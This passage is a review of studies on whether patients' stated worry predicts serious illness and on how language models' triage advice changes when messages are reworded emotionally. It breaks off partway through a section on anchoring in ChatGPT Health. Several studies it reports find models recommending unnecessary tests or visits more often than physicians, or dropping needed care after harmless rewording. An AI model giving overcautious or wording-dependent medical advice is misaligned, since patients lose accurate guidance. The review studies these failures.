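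Even the fully adjusted analysis leaves out most of what a call-handler would learn from the conversation. The "reason for calling" was only a broad category, such as illness or injury, and was missing for 24% of calls. Someone may choose a 5 because they are struggling to breathe, which the call-handler would find out anyway. The study therefore can't show how much the rating adds once the call-handler knows the symptoms, and Gamst-Jensen and colleagues do not conclude that the rating would make telephone triage more precise.

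The ratings may also be more informative at some ages than at others. *Characteristics and triage in older citizens calling a semi-acute medical helpline*, by Johansen, Folke and colleagues, reports on 1,525 calls about older people to the same helpline. Admission followed 9% of the calls with a rating of 1 or 2, 16% of those with a 3 and 27% of those with a 4 or 5. But more than half of these callers gave a 4 or 5, so a high rating did little to distinguish one call from another. The likelihood ratio for a 4 or 5 works out at about 1.4, compared with about 2.0 in the 2017 cohort.

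### Showing the rating to call-handlers

If worry predicts admission, telling call-handlers about it might improve their decisions. Gamst-Jensen, Christensen and colleagues (2019) tested this on the same calls in *Impact of caller's degree-of-worry on triage response*. A computer randomly chose whether the call-handler's screen showed the rating, which it did for 5,705 calls and did not for 5,708. The researchers expected the rating to reduce referrals for face-to-face care, which call-handlers often make to be on the safe side.

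Giving call-handlers the caller's worry rating made no detectable difference to how often they referred callers for face-to-face care. They referred 53.6% of callers when they had the rating and 52.5% when they did not (odds ratio 1.05, confidence interval 0.98 to 1.14).

To find out why, the researchers interviewed 13 call-handlers three weeks after the trial. Some said they could not trust callers' ratings. Others thought the scale put too much responsibility on the caller, or that using it meant setting aside their professional approach. Many believed their own intuition was just as good. Clinicians discount pain scores in a similar way, but these call-handlers doubted callers in general rather than one group.

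There were also practical problems. The rating appeared too far from the main patient details, another computer system went live at the same time, and one call-handler described "a forest of information on the screens". Only a third of callers took part and half of those were in the control group, so a rating appeared in only about one call in seven, too rarely for staff to get into the habit of using it. The researchers had told staff to use the rating at their discretion, without saying how to respond to a 2 or a 5.

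Poor design is probably the better explanation for the result, since call-handlers cannot reject a rating they have not noticed. The researchers' later paper on the cohort also attributed the lack of effect to call-handlers not paying attention to the rating. But in spot checks during the trial, between 82% and 100% of call-handlers knew about the study and where to find the rating, so at least some of them could have used it and chose not to. The interviews cannot show how common that was, because the researchers spoke to whoever was available. Even if the screen had displayed the rating more clearly, call-handlers might have distrusted it and made the same decisions.

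The choice of outcome may also have hidden an effect. The trial compared the overall share of callers whom call-handlers referred for face-to-face care. If the rating led call-handlers to refer 50 more of the very worried callers and 50 fewer of the calm ones, as the cohort suggests they should, that share would not change. The trial therefore gives little reason to doubt that worry is evidence. It does show that giving busy people a number is not enough to make them use it.

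A few call-handlers did find the rating useful. One new call-handler said it helped with clinical decisions, and another saw it as a safety net and a way to get more information from the caller.

### Parents calling about sick children

A parent's worry is indirect evidence, since the parent has to judge someone else's illness. *How parents express their worry in calls to a medical helpline* (Gren, Pedersen and colleagues, 2022) covers the 2,857 calls in the same cohort that concerned illness in children aged 11 or under. Of these children, 55 (1.9%) later spent at least 24 hours in hospital.

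After adjustment for the child's age and sex, the odds of such a stay were 3.33 times as high when the parent rated their worry 4 or 5 as when they rated it 1 or 2. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few hospital stays (confidence interval 1.53 to 7.21). Of the 751 children with very worried parents, 24 (3.2%) had a hospital stay, compared with 9 of the 931 whose parents gave low ratings (1.0%). High worry therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, somewhat lower than for callers as a whole.

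Of the 55 children who were hospitalized, 31 had parents who reported low or medium worry. Gren and colleagues listened to recordings of 54 of the 55 calls, and parents with low ratings seemed to have called earlier in the illness, when symptoms were often mild. These parents may have judged the situation correctly when they called, before the child got worse. Call-handlers advised home care for 5 of the 9 hospitalized children whose parents reported low worry, but for only 3 of the 24 whose parents reported high worry. Gren and colleagues recommend telling every parent which signs to watch for and when to call again.

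In the recordings, parents tended to be very worried when the child was getting worse, when symptoms had come on quickly or when treatment was not working. Nearly three-quarters of the mentions of breathing trouble came from parents who rated their worry 4 or 5. Parents of children with a chronic disease were often calmer, possibly because they had seen the symptoms before. So a rating partly reflects the illness and partly reflects how familiar the parent is with it. Two parents could give very different ratings for the same kind of asthma attack if one had been through ten attacks and the other none.

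Five of the 54 calls came from parents who spoke Danish with a foreign accent, and four of the five had rated their worry as high. Call-handlers interrupted or ignored these parents more often than other callers, especially at the start of the call, and asked them fewer questions about the child's general condition and about symptoms such as a rash or a stiff neck. One call-handler repeatedly cut off a father whose Danish was quite understandable as he tried to explain that his feverish son had asthma and was wheezing. Such interruptions keep parents from giving the facts that would explain their worry. All five children later spent at least a day in hospital. Five calls are too few to show how common such treatment is, and some of the difficulty came from misunderstandings over words.

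Thilsted and colleagues studied 6,869 adult patients in the same cohort. Among callers with a non-Western background, 54.7% rated their worry 4 or 5, compared with 35.6% of ethnic Danes, an odds ratio of 2.9 after adjustment for age and sex. High ratings were also somewhat more common among people who were single, had little education or had low incomes.

As with group differences in pain scores, this does not show that a high rating from these callers is weaker evidence. Thilsted and colleagues note that the same groups have higher rates of disease, and they did not compare how well the ratings predicted admission in each group. They advise questioning a very worried caller more thoroughly when the call-handler sees no urgency, which is nearly the opposite of what happened to the five parents.

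### "Are you worried your child is getting worse?"

In 2020, staff in the children's emergency department at Monash Health in Melbourne began asking the accompanying adult, "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" before each check of the child's vital signs, such as heart rate and breathing rate. Clinicians chose this narrower question because almost every parent in the department is worried to some degree. *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!* (Mills, Lin and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the results for more than 24,000 children over 26 months.

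Children whose caregiver said yes at least once were more likely to go into intensive care (6.9% against 1.8%) and to need a ventilator (1.1% against 0.2%). *Are You Worried Your Child Is Getting Worse?*, a review of the study on the children's medicine website Don't Forget the Bubbles, gives a crude odds ratio of 4.04 for intensive care. After adjustment it was 1.72 (confidence interval 1.40 to 2.11). There was no adjusted association with death, but deaths were so rare that the study was unlikely to detect an association.

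The adjustment is more demanding than the one in Copenhagen because it includes the urgency category that staff gave the child on arrival, as well as any abnormal vital signs. An odds ratio of 1.72 therefore means the caregiver's answer added information to what staff had already measured. The adjusted odds ratios for abnormal vital signs ranged from 1.12 for heart rate to 1.26 for breathing rate, according to HealthDay's *Caregiver concern can be key to identifying critical illness in hospitalized children* (2025). These figures understate the predictive value of vital signs on their own, because the urgency category, which reflects how ill the child seemed, already accounts for part of it.

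Caregivers' worry sometimes gave an early warning. In about 19% of the 1,898 cases with both a worried caregiver and an abnormal vital sign, the worry came first, by a median of 7.3 hours.

The crude figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 for a yes, close to the 2.4 for a rating of 5 in Copenhagen. They also imply that about half of the children who went into intensive care had a caregiver who never said yes. A no should therefore not cancel other signs of danger.

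Lynnette Hoffman reports in *Is a parent's instinct more powerful than objective metrics?* that caregivers said yes only once in every 21 times that staff asked whether they were worried. The researchers offer this figure as an answer to clinicians who expected every parent to be worried. But staff asked about eight times per visit on average, and 19.5% of caregivers said yes at least once. Sicker children tend to stay longer and have more checks, so their caregivers had more chances to say yes. That alone could create some association between a yes and intensive care.

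The wording matters because a caregiver who is asked whether a child is "getting worse" has to compare the child's condition now with an hour ago, which removes much of the difference between anxious and relaxed parents. Public hospitals in New South Wales have had to ask this question since 30 September 2025, and Hoffman reports that under their guidance, staff should not shorten it to whether the parent is worried. When a caregiver at Monash said yes, staff asked what had changed and what the concern was.

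Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, tested a different question in a similar setting, a hospital emergency department in Riga. They asked parents of feverish children whether this illness seemed different from, or more severe than, earlier ones. Of the parents whose children had a serious bacterial infection, 83% said yes, compared with 59% of those whose children did not. A yes was therefore only weak evidence of serious infection, with a likelihood ratio of 1.4. A no was more informative, with a ratio of 0.4, much as with the headache question.

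This result is weaker than those from general practice, where the same judgement had helped doctors find the few seriously ill children. One likely reason is that the parents in Riga had already decided that the illness warranted a trip to hospital, and the study left out the mildest cases. When most parents think that something is unusual, that opinion does little to identify the seriously ill children. The study also included only 162 children, and parents could fill in the questionnaire up to 48 hours after admission, when some may have known more about the illness.

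### Did worry itself get people admitted?

Hospital admission depends on doctors' decisions as well as on illness. If worried people press harder, or if doctors give in to them more easily, worry could predict admission without predicting disease. Gamst-Jensen and colleagues concede that patients who show their worry openly may be more likely to get treatment. There is some reason to think worry influences doctors. *The Role of Parental Concerns in the Recognition of Sepsis in Children* describes a study of 3,980 Belgian children in which parental concern was the factor most strongly associated with a clinician's gut feeling that something was wrong (odds ratio 26.9). Doctor and parent may have noticed the same signs in the child, or the parent's alarm may have affected the doctor.

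At Monash, a yes to the question about deterioration led to a review by a nurse and a doctor within half an hour, Hoffman reports. The review could lead to an intensive care bed that the child would not otherwise have had, or it could catch a problem early enough to make intensive care unnecessary. In the second case, the study would understate the value of the concern.

Two features of the Copenhagen study make it less likely that this explanation accounts for everything. The displayed rating had no detectable effect on triage, so the number itself is unlikely to have got people into hospital, though a worried voice on the phone still could have. The researchers also counted only stays of at least 24 hours, and a doctor is less likely to keep a patient overnight to calm them down than to see them for an hour.

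The 24-hour rule, however, leaves out dangerous conditions that a hospital treats or rules out within a day, which may include some cases of chest pain. If worried callers had many of these, the true association between worry and severe illness is stronger than the study found.

Another weakness is that only 33% of callers agreed to take part. Those who did resembled callers in general in age, sex and the advice they received, but nobody knows how worried the others were. The most frightened callers may have refused to answer a survey while they waited for help, and people with limited Danish may have found it hard to follow. The Monash study had answers for a similar share of eligible visits, 24,239 of 73,845. It was also limited to visits with at least one full set of vital signs after triage, which excluded many children with minor illnesses.

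Worry also fails to predict some outcomes. Thomsen, Mygind and colleagues (2024), in *Degree of Worry and unscheduled returns to the emergency department*, studied 824 patients and found a crude odds ratio of only 1.03 for an unplanned return within 30 days. Parner, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of patient worry following major emergency abdominal surgery*, asked patients to rate their worry from 0 to 10 at four points after surgery. They found that high worry at 30 days was associated with less time alive and out of hospital by day 90, but found no such association at the other points, when far fewer patients replied.

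The patients in that surgical study said they worried about relapse and disease, but also about daily life, food and the future. A high worry rating can reflect any of these, and only some of them are relevant to whether a person needs urgent care.

### Asking about worry and guessing it

All of these studies asked a direct question, and none measured how worried someone sounded, which words they chose or how often they repeated themselves. The likelihood ratio of 2.4 was measured for the answer "5" on a scale that everyone heard in the same form. An assistant that applied it to "PLEASE help, this is unbearable" would be using a number that nobody has measured for such messages.

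If listeners could tell how worried callers are, their judgment could replace the callers' own ratings. "We feel with our ears already," one call-handler in the Copenhagen trial said. In *How well do nurses know their patients?*, Gamst-Jensen, Trondarson and colleagues (2023) tested whether emergency department nurses could judge their patients' worry. Patients rated their worry from 1 to 10, and the nurse looking after each of them guessed the rating. The researchers then grouped the ratings into low, middle and high, and nurse and patient matched in only 85 of 194 pairs (43.8%). The weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.19. The nurses could see their patients' faces, unlike a call-handler or an assistant reading text.

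Guessing a caller's worry inaccurately, instead of asking for a rating, loses most of the evidence the rating provides. In the Copenhagen cohort, about 65% of callers whose patient went into hospital rated their worry 4 or 5, compared with 32% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 2.0. Suppose a listener guesses "very worried" for 60% of the callers who would give a 4 or 5 and for 35% of those who wouldn't, which is roughly as inaccurate as the nurses were. The listener would then guess "very worried" for about 51% of callers whose patient went into hospital and 43% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. A stated rating of 4 or 5 raises the estimated risk of admission from 5.1% to about 10%, while the guess raises it only to about 6%.

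This assumes that the listener's impression is related to the illness only through worry. But illness can also directly affect how someone speaks or writes. A caller may be gasping between words, or a message may be confused in a way that suggests a stroke. A listener should treat these as symptoms, however calm or upset the person seems.

Staff also cannot rely on people to volunteer their worry. According to Monash University's *Research finds a parent's intuition for their child's health is hard to beat*, many families do not know that they can request an urgent review in hospital, or lack the confidence to do it, so the Monash programme made staff responsible for asking about worry. Gamst-Jensen and colleagues, however, cite a Danish study of 200 recorded triage calls in which call-handlers invited fewer than 2% of callers to say how they felt.

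In an earlier test of the scale with 180 callers, Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and colleagues found that callers also gave more information about their circumstances when asked how worried they were. The researchers suggest asking callers who rate their worry as 4 why they chose that number. One caller may answer that the pain has moved and the painkillers have stopped working, and another that a neighbour died of something similar last month. The first answer contains new facts about the illness, while the second explains a fear that the call-handler can address directly.

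## The same question rewritten in emotional language

The callers in the helpline studies differed in age, illness and much else besides how worried they were. An experiment can hold the other factors constant by changing only the wording. Researchers rewrite a patient's message to sound more emotional, give both versions to a language model and see whether its advice changes.

### How the rewriting works

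Such a rewrite is a tone perturbation, meaning that it changes how a message sounds while trying to keep its facts the same. A language model usually does the rewriting, with instructions about which words to add. Three studies from MIT, all led by Abinitha Gourabathina, used a dramatic style that they call "colorful" and a hesitant one that they call "uncertain". For an invented message, the versions might look like this:

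| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Plain | I've had a headache since about six this evening. It's at the back of my head and paracetamol hasn't helped. Should I see someone? |
| Colorful | Wow, I've had quite a headache since about six this evening! It's really at the back of my head and paracetamol hasn't helped at all. Should I see someone? |
| Uncertain | I think I've had a headache since maybe six this evening. It's sort of at the back of my head and paracetamol possibly hasn't helped. I suppose I should see someone? |

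The researchers then asked the model the same three yes/no questions about each version. Should the patient manage the problem at home? Should the patient come in to a clinic or emergency department? Does the patient need a medical resource, such as a blood test, a scan or a referral?

A model can give different answers to the same message on different runs, so a fair test also has to measure how often that happens. If the advice changes for 5% of messages when the model is given the plain version again, and for 12% when it is given the colorful version, the rewrite accounts for 7 percentage points. Comparing the answers with doctors' answers shows whether the new advice is worse or merely different.

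The messages came mainly from two collections. One holds posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors health questions. The other, OncQA, pairs invented records of cancer patients with messages to their care team.

### Advice that changes with the wording

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model, Palmyra-Med, on about 200 messages. They made nine altered versions of each message. Besides the two changes of tone, they swapped or removed the patient's gender, replaced full stops with exclamation marks, put the text in all capitals or all lower case, and added typos or extra spaces. For the colorful version, they told a small Llama model to add exclamations such as "good heavens" and intensifiers such as "really" and "very".

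On average across the nine alterations, the models changed their advice about managing at home for 7.3% more of the messages than they did when given the original message again. Colorful wording had the largest effect (12.9%), followed by uncertain wording (9.8%). Colorful wording also had the largest effect on advice about visits (5.4%) and about tests and referrals (6.9%).

The researchers found that advice about self-management changed 7 to 9% more often, counting changes towards both more care and less. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes this as an increase in suggestions to self-manage, which is not quite right. Switches towards self-management rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average, and by 6.5 after colorful rewrites. Some of those patients could safely stay at home, but where the researchers had doctors' answers to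 compare, mistaken switches to self-management rose by 4.1 points on average and by 5.9 after colorful rewrites.

By these figures, only about half of the additional changes after colorful rewrites (6.5 of 12.9 points) were towards less care, so the rest must have been towards more. Overall accuracy did not change, which means about as many answers became right as became wrong. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore call the advice brittle and do not claim that a particular alteration will reliably push it in one direction.

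The other alterations suggest that much of this has little to do with emotion. Exclamation marks changed the self-management advice for 6.8% more of the messages and capitals for 5.4%, but stray spaces did so for 6.4% and lower case, which is rarely a sign of panic, for 6.0%. Colorful wording had a larger effect than any of these, though its margin of error overlaps with all of theirs except that for capitals.

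The colorful messages also didn't express much distress. They were 10% to 15% longer than the originals, and an automatic measure of sentiment scored them as slightly less negative. A model may interpret "good heavens" as theatrical, or even cheerful. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models respond to a dramatic manner than of how they respond to fear.

The study also found more errors for female patients, but the best-known figure, a gap of about 7%, comes from messages with stray spaces. Across most of the alterations, the models dropped advice to see a clinician more often for women than for men, including for women who needed to see one. Their advice about managing at home changed more for men overall, but they wrongly told more women to stay at home.

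Similar gaps appeared when researchers removed all signs of gender and grouped patients by the gender the model predicted. Earlier research on authorship associates colorful and uncertain language with women. Dramatic wording could therefore affect the advice indirectly, by leading the model to classify the writer as a woman. The published results do not separate this indirect effect from a direct effect of tone.

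### A comparison with medical students

The models' changes would be less worrying if medically trained readers also changed their advice after a rewrite. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 36 medical students and four models, using 100 of the patient messages and four rewrites of each. The models were again GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a version of Palmyra-Med. Three students read each version, and no student saw more than one version of the same message.

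The students recommended managing at home far more often than the models, by about 37 percentage points. The models almost never recommended it and nearly always wanted tests or referrals. The students also seemed to give steadier advice across the rewrites. The researchers measured steadiness by mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original message reveals about the answer to the rewritten one:

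mutual information = the sum, over each pair of answers, of P(before and after) × log [P(before and after) ÷ (P(before) × P(after))]

This measure works poorly for a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer. Suppose a student recommends self-management for half of the patients and changes 10% of the answers after a rewrite. With logarithms to base 2, the student scores about 0.53. A model that recommends self-management for 2% of patients and never changes an answer is steadier than the student, but it scores only about 0.14 because answers that hardly vary carry little information.

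The students' higher scores on self-management and on tests may therefore be partly due to how lopsided the models' answers were. The scores do not measure how often each side changed its answers, which is what matters to a patient.

Presentation affected the students too. In another part of the study, they recommended self-management over 30% more often when they read an AI-written summary of a conversation with the patient than when they read a description written by a person. The models' recommendations hardly changed. The summaries may have left out or toned down relevant details, so doctors could underreact if their clinic uses an AI system to summarize patients' messages.

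### Ten physicians and five newer models

The largest of the three studies, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has a better comparison group. The researchers recruited ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience, who gave 7,356 sets of answers. They also collected 226,191 responses from five models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1-32B, MedGemma-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B. The benchmark has 6,232 scenarios, counting each version of a case separately, but only 590 of them change the tone, half making it colorful and half uncertain.

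Three physicians reviewed the messages, and their majority answer to each original counted as correct. On the originals, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%. Colorful rewrites lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.11 percentage points and Qwen's by 15.91. MedGemma lost at most 3.62 points under any rewrite, but it had the lowest accuracy on the originals.

These rewrites were much milder than the ones from 2025. The instructions allowed at most one or two intensifiers per sentence and banned capitals and words such as "URGENT". In the researchers' example, a woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes writes that they "really sometimes hurt". It is striking that such a small change could matter, but the result is weak evidence of how models respond to someone who is extremely upset.

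The physicians also lost about 5 points after colorful rewrites. Part of that loss is probably an artefact, because the physicians who read an original message also set its correct answer, so they were almost bound to agree with it most of the time. Other physicians read the rewritten version, and they would have agreed somewhat less often even if the tone had not affected them.

The researchers rewrote the same collection of Reddit posts in all four ways, which allows a closer comparison. The figures are the average percentage of correct answers across the three questions.

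| Reader | Original | Gender swapped | Gender removed | Uncertain | Colorful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1 | 83.7 | 83.5 | 85.2 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9 | 84.5 | 82.8 | 81.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.1 | 78.2 | 80.4 | 78.8 | 80.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.8 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 72.5 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 73.2 | 57.9 | 55.4 | 61.4 | 61.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 69.5 | 70.3 | 67.7 | 67.9 | 64.2 |

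Physicians did about as badly on colorful messages as on messages rewritten with a different gender, which fits the explanation that the loss came mostly from the change of readers. Among the models, only GPT-4o and MedGemma did clearly worse on colorful messages than on either gender rewrite. For Qwen, the difference was a point or two. Llama and DeepSeek did slightly better on colorful messages.

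Gourabathina and colleagues report that changing a message's tone lowered the scores of GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen more than changing the patient's gender did. But their overall figures for gender include exam-style cases, which they did not rewrite for tone and on which some models' scores fell less. On the Reddit posts alone, much of the loss seems to come from rewriting the message, whatever the change. GPT-4o lost 10 points after colorful rewrites, but it also lost 5 when only the patient's gender changed. Gender can itself affect advice, so the 5-point loss may not come from rewriting alone. A rewrite that changed neither tone nor gender would have been a better control.

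### Too little care in 2025, too much in 2026

The 2025 study warned that emotional or untidy messages lead models to withhold care. The 2026 study found that most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and that rewriting the question often made this worse. The two findings can't both be general rules about tone, but the studies conflict less than they seem to.

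One reason is that they measured different things. The main measures of harm in 2025 compared a model's advice with its own earlier advice and counted only changes towards less care. The 2026 measure compared the advice with physicians' answers and counted recommendations of too much care as well as too little. Suppose physicians would tell 50 of 100 patients to manage at home, and a cautious model tells 10, then 15 after a rewrite. The 2025 measures would count five patients as losing care, even though the model still recommends far too much care by the 2026 measure. This is plausible because the medical students, too, recommended managing at home much more often than the models did.

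That explains how a model can be overcautious and still reduce care after a rewrite, but not why rewriting often increased unnecessary care in 2026. The answer format may be part of the reason. In 2025, the models wrote a normal reply to the patient, and a small Llama model then classified the advice. A reply that suggests rest, fluids and a call to the doctor if things get worse could be classified either way. In 2026, the models had to answer each question directly with yes or no, which may have led them to answer more cautiously.

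The rewrites also differed. "Good heavens" and "wow" add drama without describing the symptom, while "really" in front of "hurts" makes the pain sound worse. The exclamations could plausibly make the complaint seem less serious, and "really" could make it seem more serious. The two studies also used different models. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

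Even within the 2026 study, hedged wording could lead models to recommend either more care or less. One patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch. When the rewrite added hedges such as "might" and "possibly", all five models began to recommend tests or other resources that the physicians thought unnecessary. A cancer patient had had difficulty and pain when swallowing for a week. The rewrite changed "difficulty swallowing" to "some difficulty swallowing" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect. Four of the five models then stopped recommending both the visit and the tests that the physicians wanted.

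If an assistant always leaned towards more care when a user sounded upset, its errors would be predictable enough for developers to correct. Errors in both directions are harder to fix, because making the model more cautious would lead to more unnecessary visits, and making it less cautious would lead users to miss more of the visits they need.

### An emotional sentence before an exam question

The MIT researchers worked the tone into the description of the symptoms. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, instead put one short emotional sentence before a test question and left the question unchanged. In one example, the sentence "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!", which has no bearing on the answer, comes before a multiple-choice question about how to save money for a holiday.

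Earlier work had suggested that emotional phrases might even help. EmotionPrompt, a 2023 technique, added them to prompts to raise models' scores. Zhao and colleagues tested the idea more broadly, with six emotions (happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust and surprise) and six sets of questions on arithmetic, general reasoning, medicine, reading, common sense and social situations. The main models were Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

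Most of the effects were close to zero. They varied most on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. A user's feelings are more likely to seem relevant to a question about what people feel or intend than to an arithmetic problem.

The researchers also varied the emotional intensity of questions from medical exams, from "I am afraid" through "I am very afraid" to "I am extremely afraid", and did the same for the other emotions. Accuracy fell slightly and unevenly as the wording got stronger, without a sudden drop at any point. On a set of medical questions, Qwen3-14B scored about as well with emotional sentences written by four graduate students as with sentences written by GPT-4o.

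For the arithmetic questions, Zhao and colleagues also tried paraphrasing the questions themselves in emotional language, and added a fourth model, GPT-OSS. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy in every case, by 1.3 to 7.8 percentage points, while putting an emotional sentence in front of the question never lowered it by more than 1.8 points. Qwen3, for example, got 93.9% right on the original questions, 94.0% with a fearful sentence in front and 89.8% with a fearful paraphrase.

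This fits the pattern in the Reddit posts, where changing the gender often did as much damage as changing the tone. A model may answer well when the user states a feeling it can ignore, but badly when the whole question is reworded. Some of the paraphrases may also have garbled the arithmetic, in which case the rewriting is at fault.

The small effects offer only limited reassurance about medical advice. Exam questions have one correct answer, and the models already answered most of them correctly. Whether a person with a headache should go to hospital tonight is often a close call, so a slight shift in the model's estimate can change the advice. Zhao and colleagues expect that effects might be larger in long conversations and when safety is at stake. Training for warmth can also increase errors, so developers may have made some assistants more responsive to users' feelings.

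Zhao and colleagues then trained a small program to choose which of the six emotions to add to each question. On five sets of questions, it did at least as well as the average result from using one emotion throughout, and often somewhat better. They conclude that emotional wording is a weak signal whose effect depends on the question. But the program chose each emotion for its effect on the score, so we can't tell from its success whether a real user's fear is evidence of anything.

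### Does added emotion carry information?

All of these experiments count it as an error when a model changes a correct answer because of tone. That is fair only if tone carries no information, and the experimenters ensure this by rewriting the messages of mildly and seriously ill people alike. Both groups are then equally likely to send a colorful message, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

Real patients choose their own words, and their wording may be related to how ill they are, as callers' ratings of their worry were in Copenhagen. Suppose 40% of seriously ill patients and 25% of the others write colorfully. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6, and a colorful message should raise a 10% chance of serious illness to about 15%. A model that had learned this from real messages would be right to raise its estimate for real patients, but the same adjustment would count as a mistake in the experiment,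 where the correct estimate stays at 10%.

This objection is reasonable, but it does not justify everything the models did. A model that treats strong wording as a sign of illness should recommend more care after a colorful rewrite, and one that has learned to expect exaggeration should recommend less. Neither habit alone would produce changes in both directions. The 2025 figures average over four models, so some might have learned one habit and some the other, but that would not explain why lower case and stray spaces changed the advice.

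The rewriting can also go wrong in the other direction, by changing the facts. In the invented headache message, "hasn't helped" became "hasn't helped at all", which rules out partial relief. The uncertain version turned "about six" into "maybe six", and how a headache began can matter a great deal to a diagnosis. A model that changed its advice after such a rewrite might be responding sensibly to the changed facts.

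Gourabathina and colleagues answer this by using physicians as a check. For each of the three questions, they compared accuracy only on cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same before and after the rewrite. They reason that if a rewrite had changed the medical facts enough to matter, the physicians should have changed their advice. Readers can also use the published figures to separate the changes of tone from the changes of gender. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

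| Reader | All four rewrites | Colorful only | Uncertain only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −3.9 | −5.9 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −5.4 | −5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −14.8 | −16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −13.7 | −13.4 |

GPT-4o's loss after colorful rewrites is about half as large in these cases as in the full set. This suggests some of its original loss came from messages that physicians also judged differently, either because the rewrite changed the facts or because the case was a close call. Qwen and DeepSeek still lost about 14 points, so altered facts are unlikely to explain most of their loss.

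The physicians' +0.8 does not show that physicians ignore tone. The researchers kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority had not changed, so the physicians were bound to look steady. For the changes of tone, this selection removed between 9% and 26% of the cases, depending on the question. The table is still useful as evidence about the models.

Gourabathina and colleagues also concede that an unchanged yes or no does not prove that two messages are medically equivalent. A physician might judge a patient's pain to be somewhat worse after reading the rewrite and still give the same answer, because the patient needed to be seen anyway. They acknowledge that a program wrote the emotional language and that people may express emotion differently.

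More fundamentally, physicians' advice may not be the right standard. Physicians who give the same advice whatever the tone give tone no weight, which is correct only if it deserves none. Clinicians have discounted patients' reports of pain that they should have believed, and an assistant that learned from them to ignore strong wording might repeat that mistake.

To learn how much weight a patient's tone should get, researchers would need real messages from patients whose later diagnoses are known. They could measure how much more common strong wording is among seriously ill patients, then check whether a model's estimate moves by about that much. Artificial rewrites can't determine that weight, but they can show that a model is inconsistent, and the evidence of inconsistency is strong for some of these models.

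### Newer models

None of the models in the three MIT studies is a leading model at the end of 2026. Two studies of newer models test something close to tone, but neither varies how emotional the patient sounds.

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether medical treatments work. They gave each model summaries of the relevant clinical trials and worded the question either positively ("Does this work?") or negatively ("Does this not work?"). A model's two answers agreed about what the trials showed 76.2% of the time when it was asked the same positive question twice, and 72.0% of the time when one question was positive and the other negative. Wording therefore had an effect, but most of the disagreement arose even when the wording was identical. The effect grew when a simulated user kept pressing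 the same view over several messages.

*Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI* (Nadkarni, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models to see how a single vivid detail affects a diagnosis. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and muscle pain for five days, most probably from an ordinary respiratory infection. A second version adds that he returned from Nigeria about a week before he fell ill, which suggests malaria. The researchers chose details that made another diagnosis more plausible but not the most probable one.

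Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together chose the tempting diagnosis in 0.1% of answers without the detail and 59.4% with it. The clinicians, who included medical students, chose it in 2.0% and 27.8% of answers. The models had to answer without their extended reasoning mode, which may have increased the detail's effect on them. The test also asked only for the most probable diagnosis, whereas a doctor would rightly consider malaria even if it was less likely.

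These results cannot be carried over to tone, because a journey to Nigeria is a fact about the patient's exposure and an exclamation mark is not. They do show that a model with strong general ability can still give one striking detail too much weight. Instructions made a large difference, though. Across a wider set of 100 cases, the three models chose the tempting diagnosis 50.7% of the time without these instructions. That fell to 25.6% when they were told to consider how common each disease is and not to be swayed by vivid details, and rose to 73.5% when they were told to avoid missing rare or serious diseases.

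## Played-down symptoms and crisis warnings in ChatGPT Health

A message can also make a problem sound milder than it is. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for health questions, handles such messages. Two days after its launch on 7 January 2026, they began sending it messages in which a friend or relative had already given an opinion about the symptoms. They also checked whether it showed a crisis warning to people who reported suicidal thoughts.

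The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios and made two versions of each, one with only the patient's symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. Each of these 60 cases came in 16 variations, which produced 960 responses. The variations combined four factors: whether the patient was white or Black, was a man or a woman, passed on someone else's opinion, and had trouble getting care, for example because of poor insurance.

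ChatGPT Health had to choose between monitoring the problem at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours and going to an emergency department immediately. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the correct answers. Half of the vignettes were clear cases with one correct level of urgency, and half were borderline cases, such as a suspected blood clot in a deep vein, where two neighbouring levels were both reasonable.

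### When a friend says it's nothing

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to an opinion or number heard earlier. A doctor who is told "it's just a virus" before seeing a patient may interpret every symptom as viral. In this test, the anchor was a sentence in the patient's message, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious."

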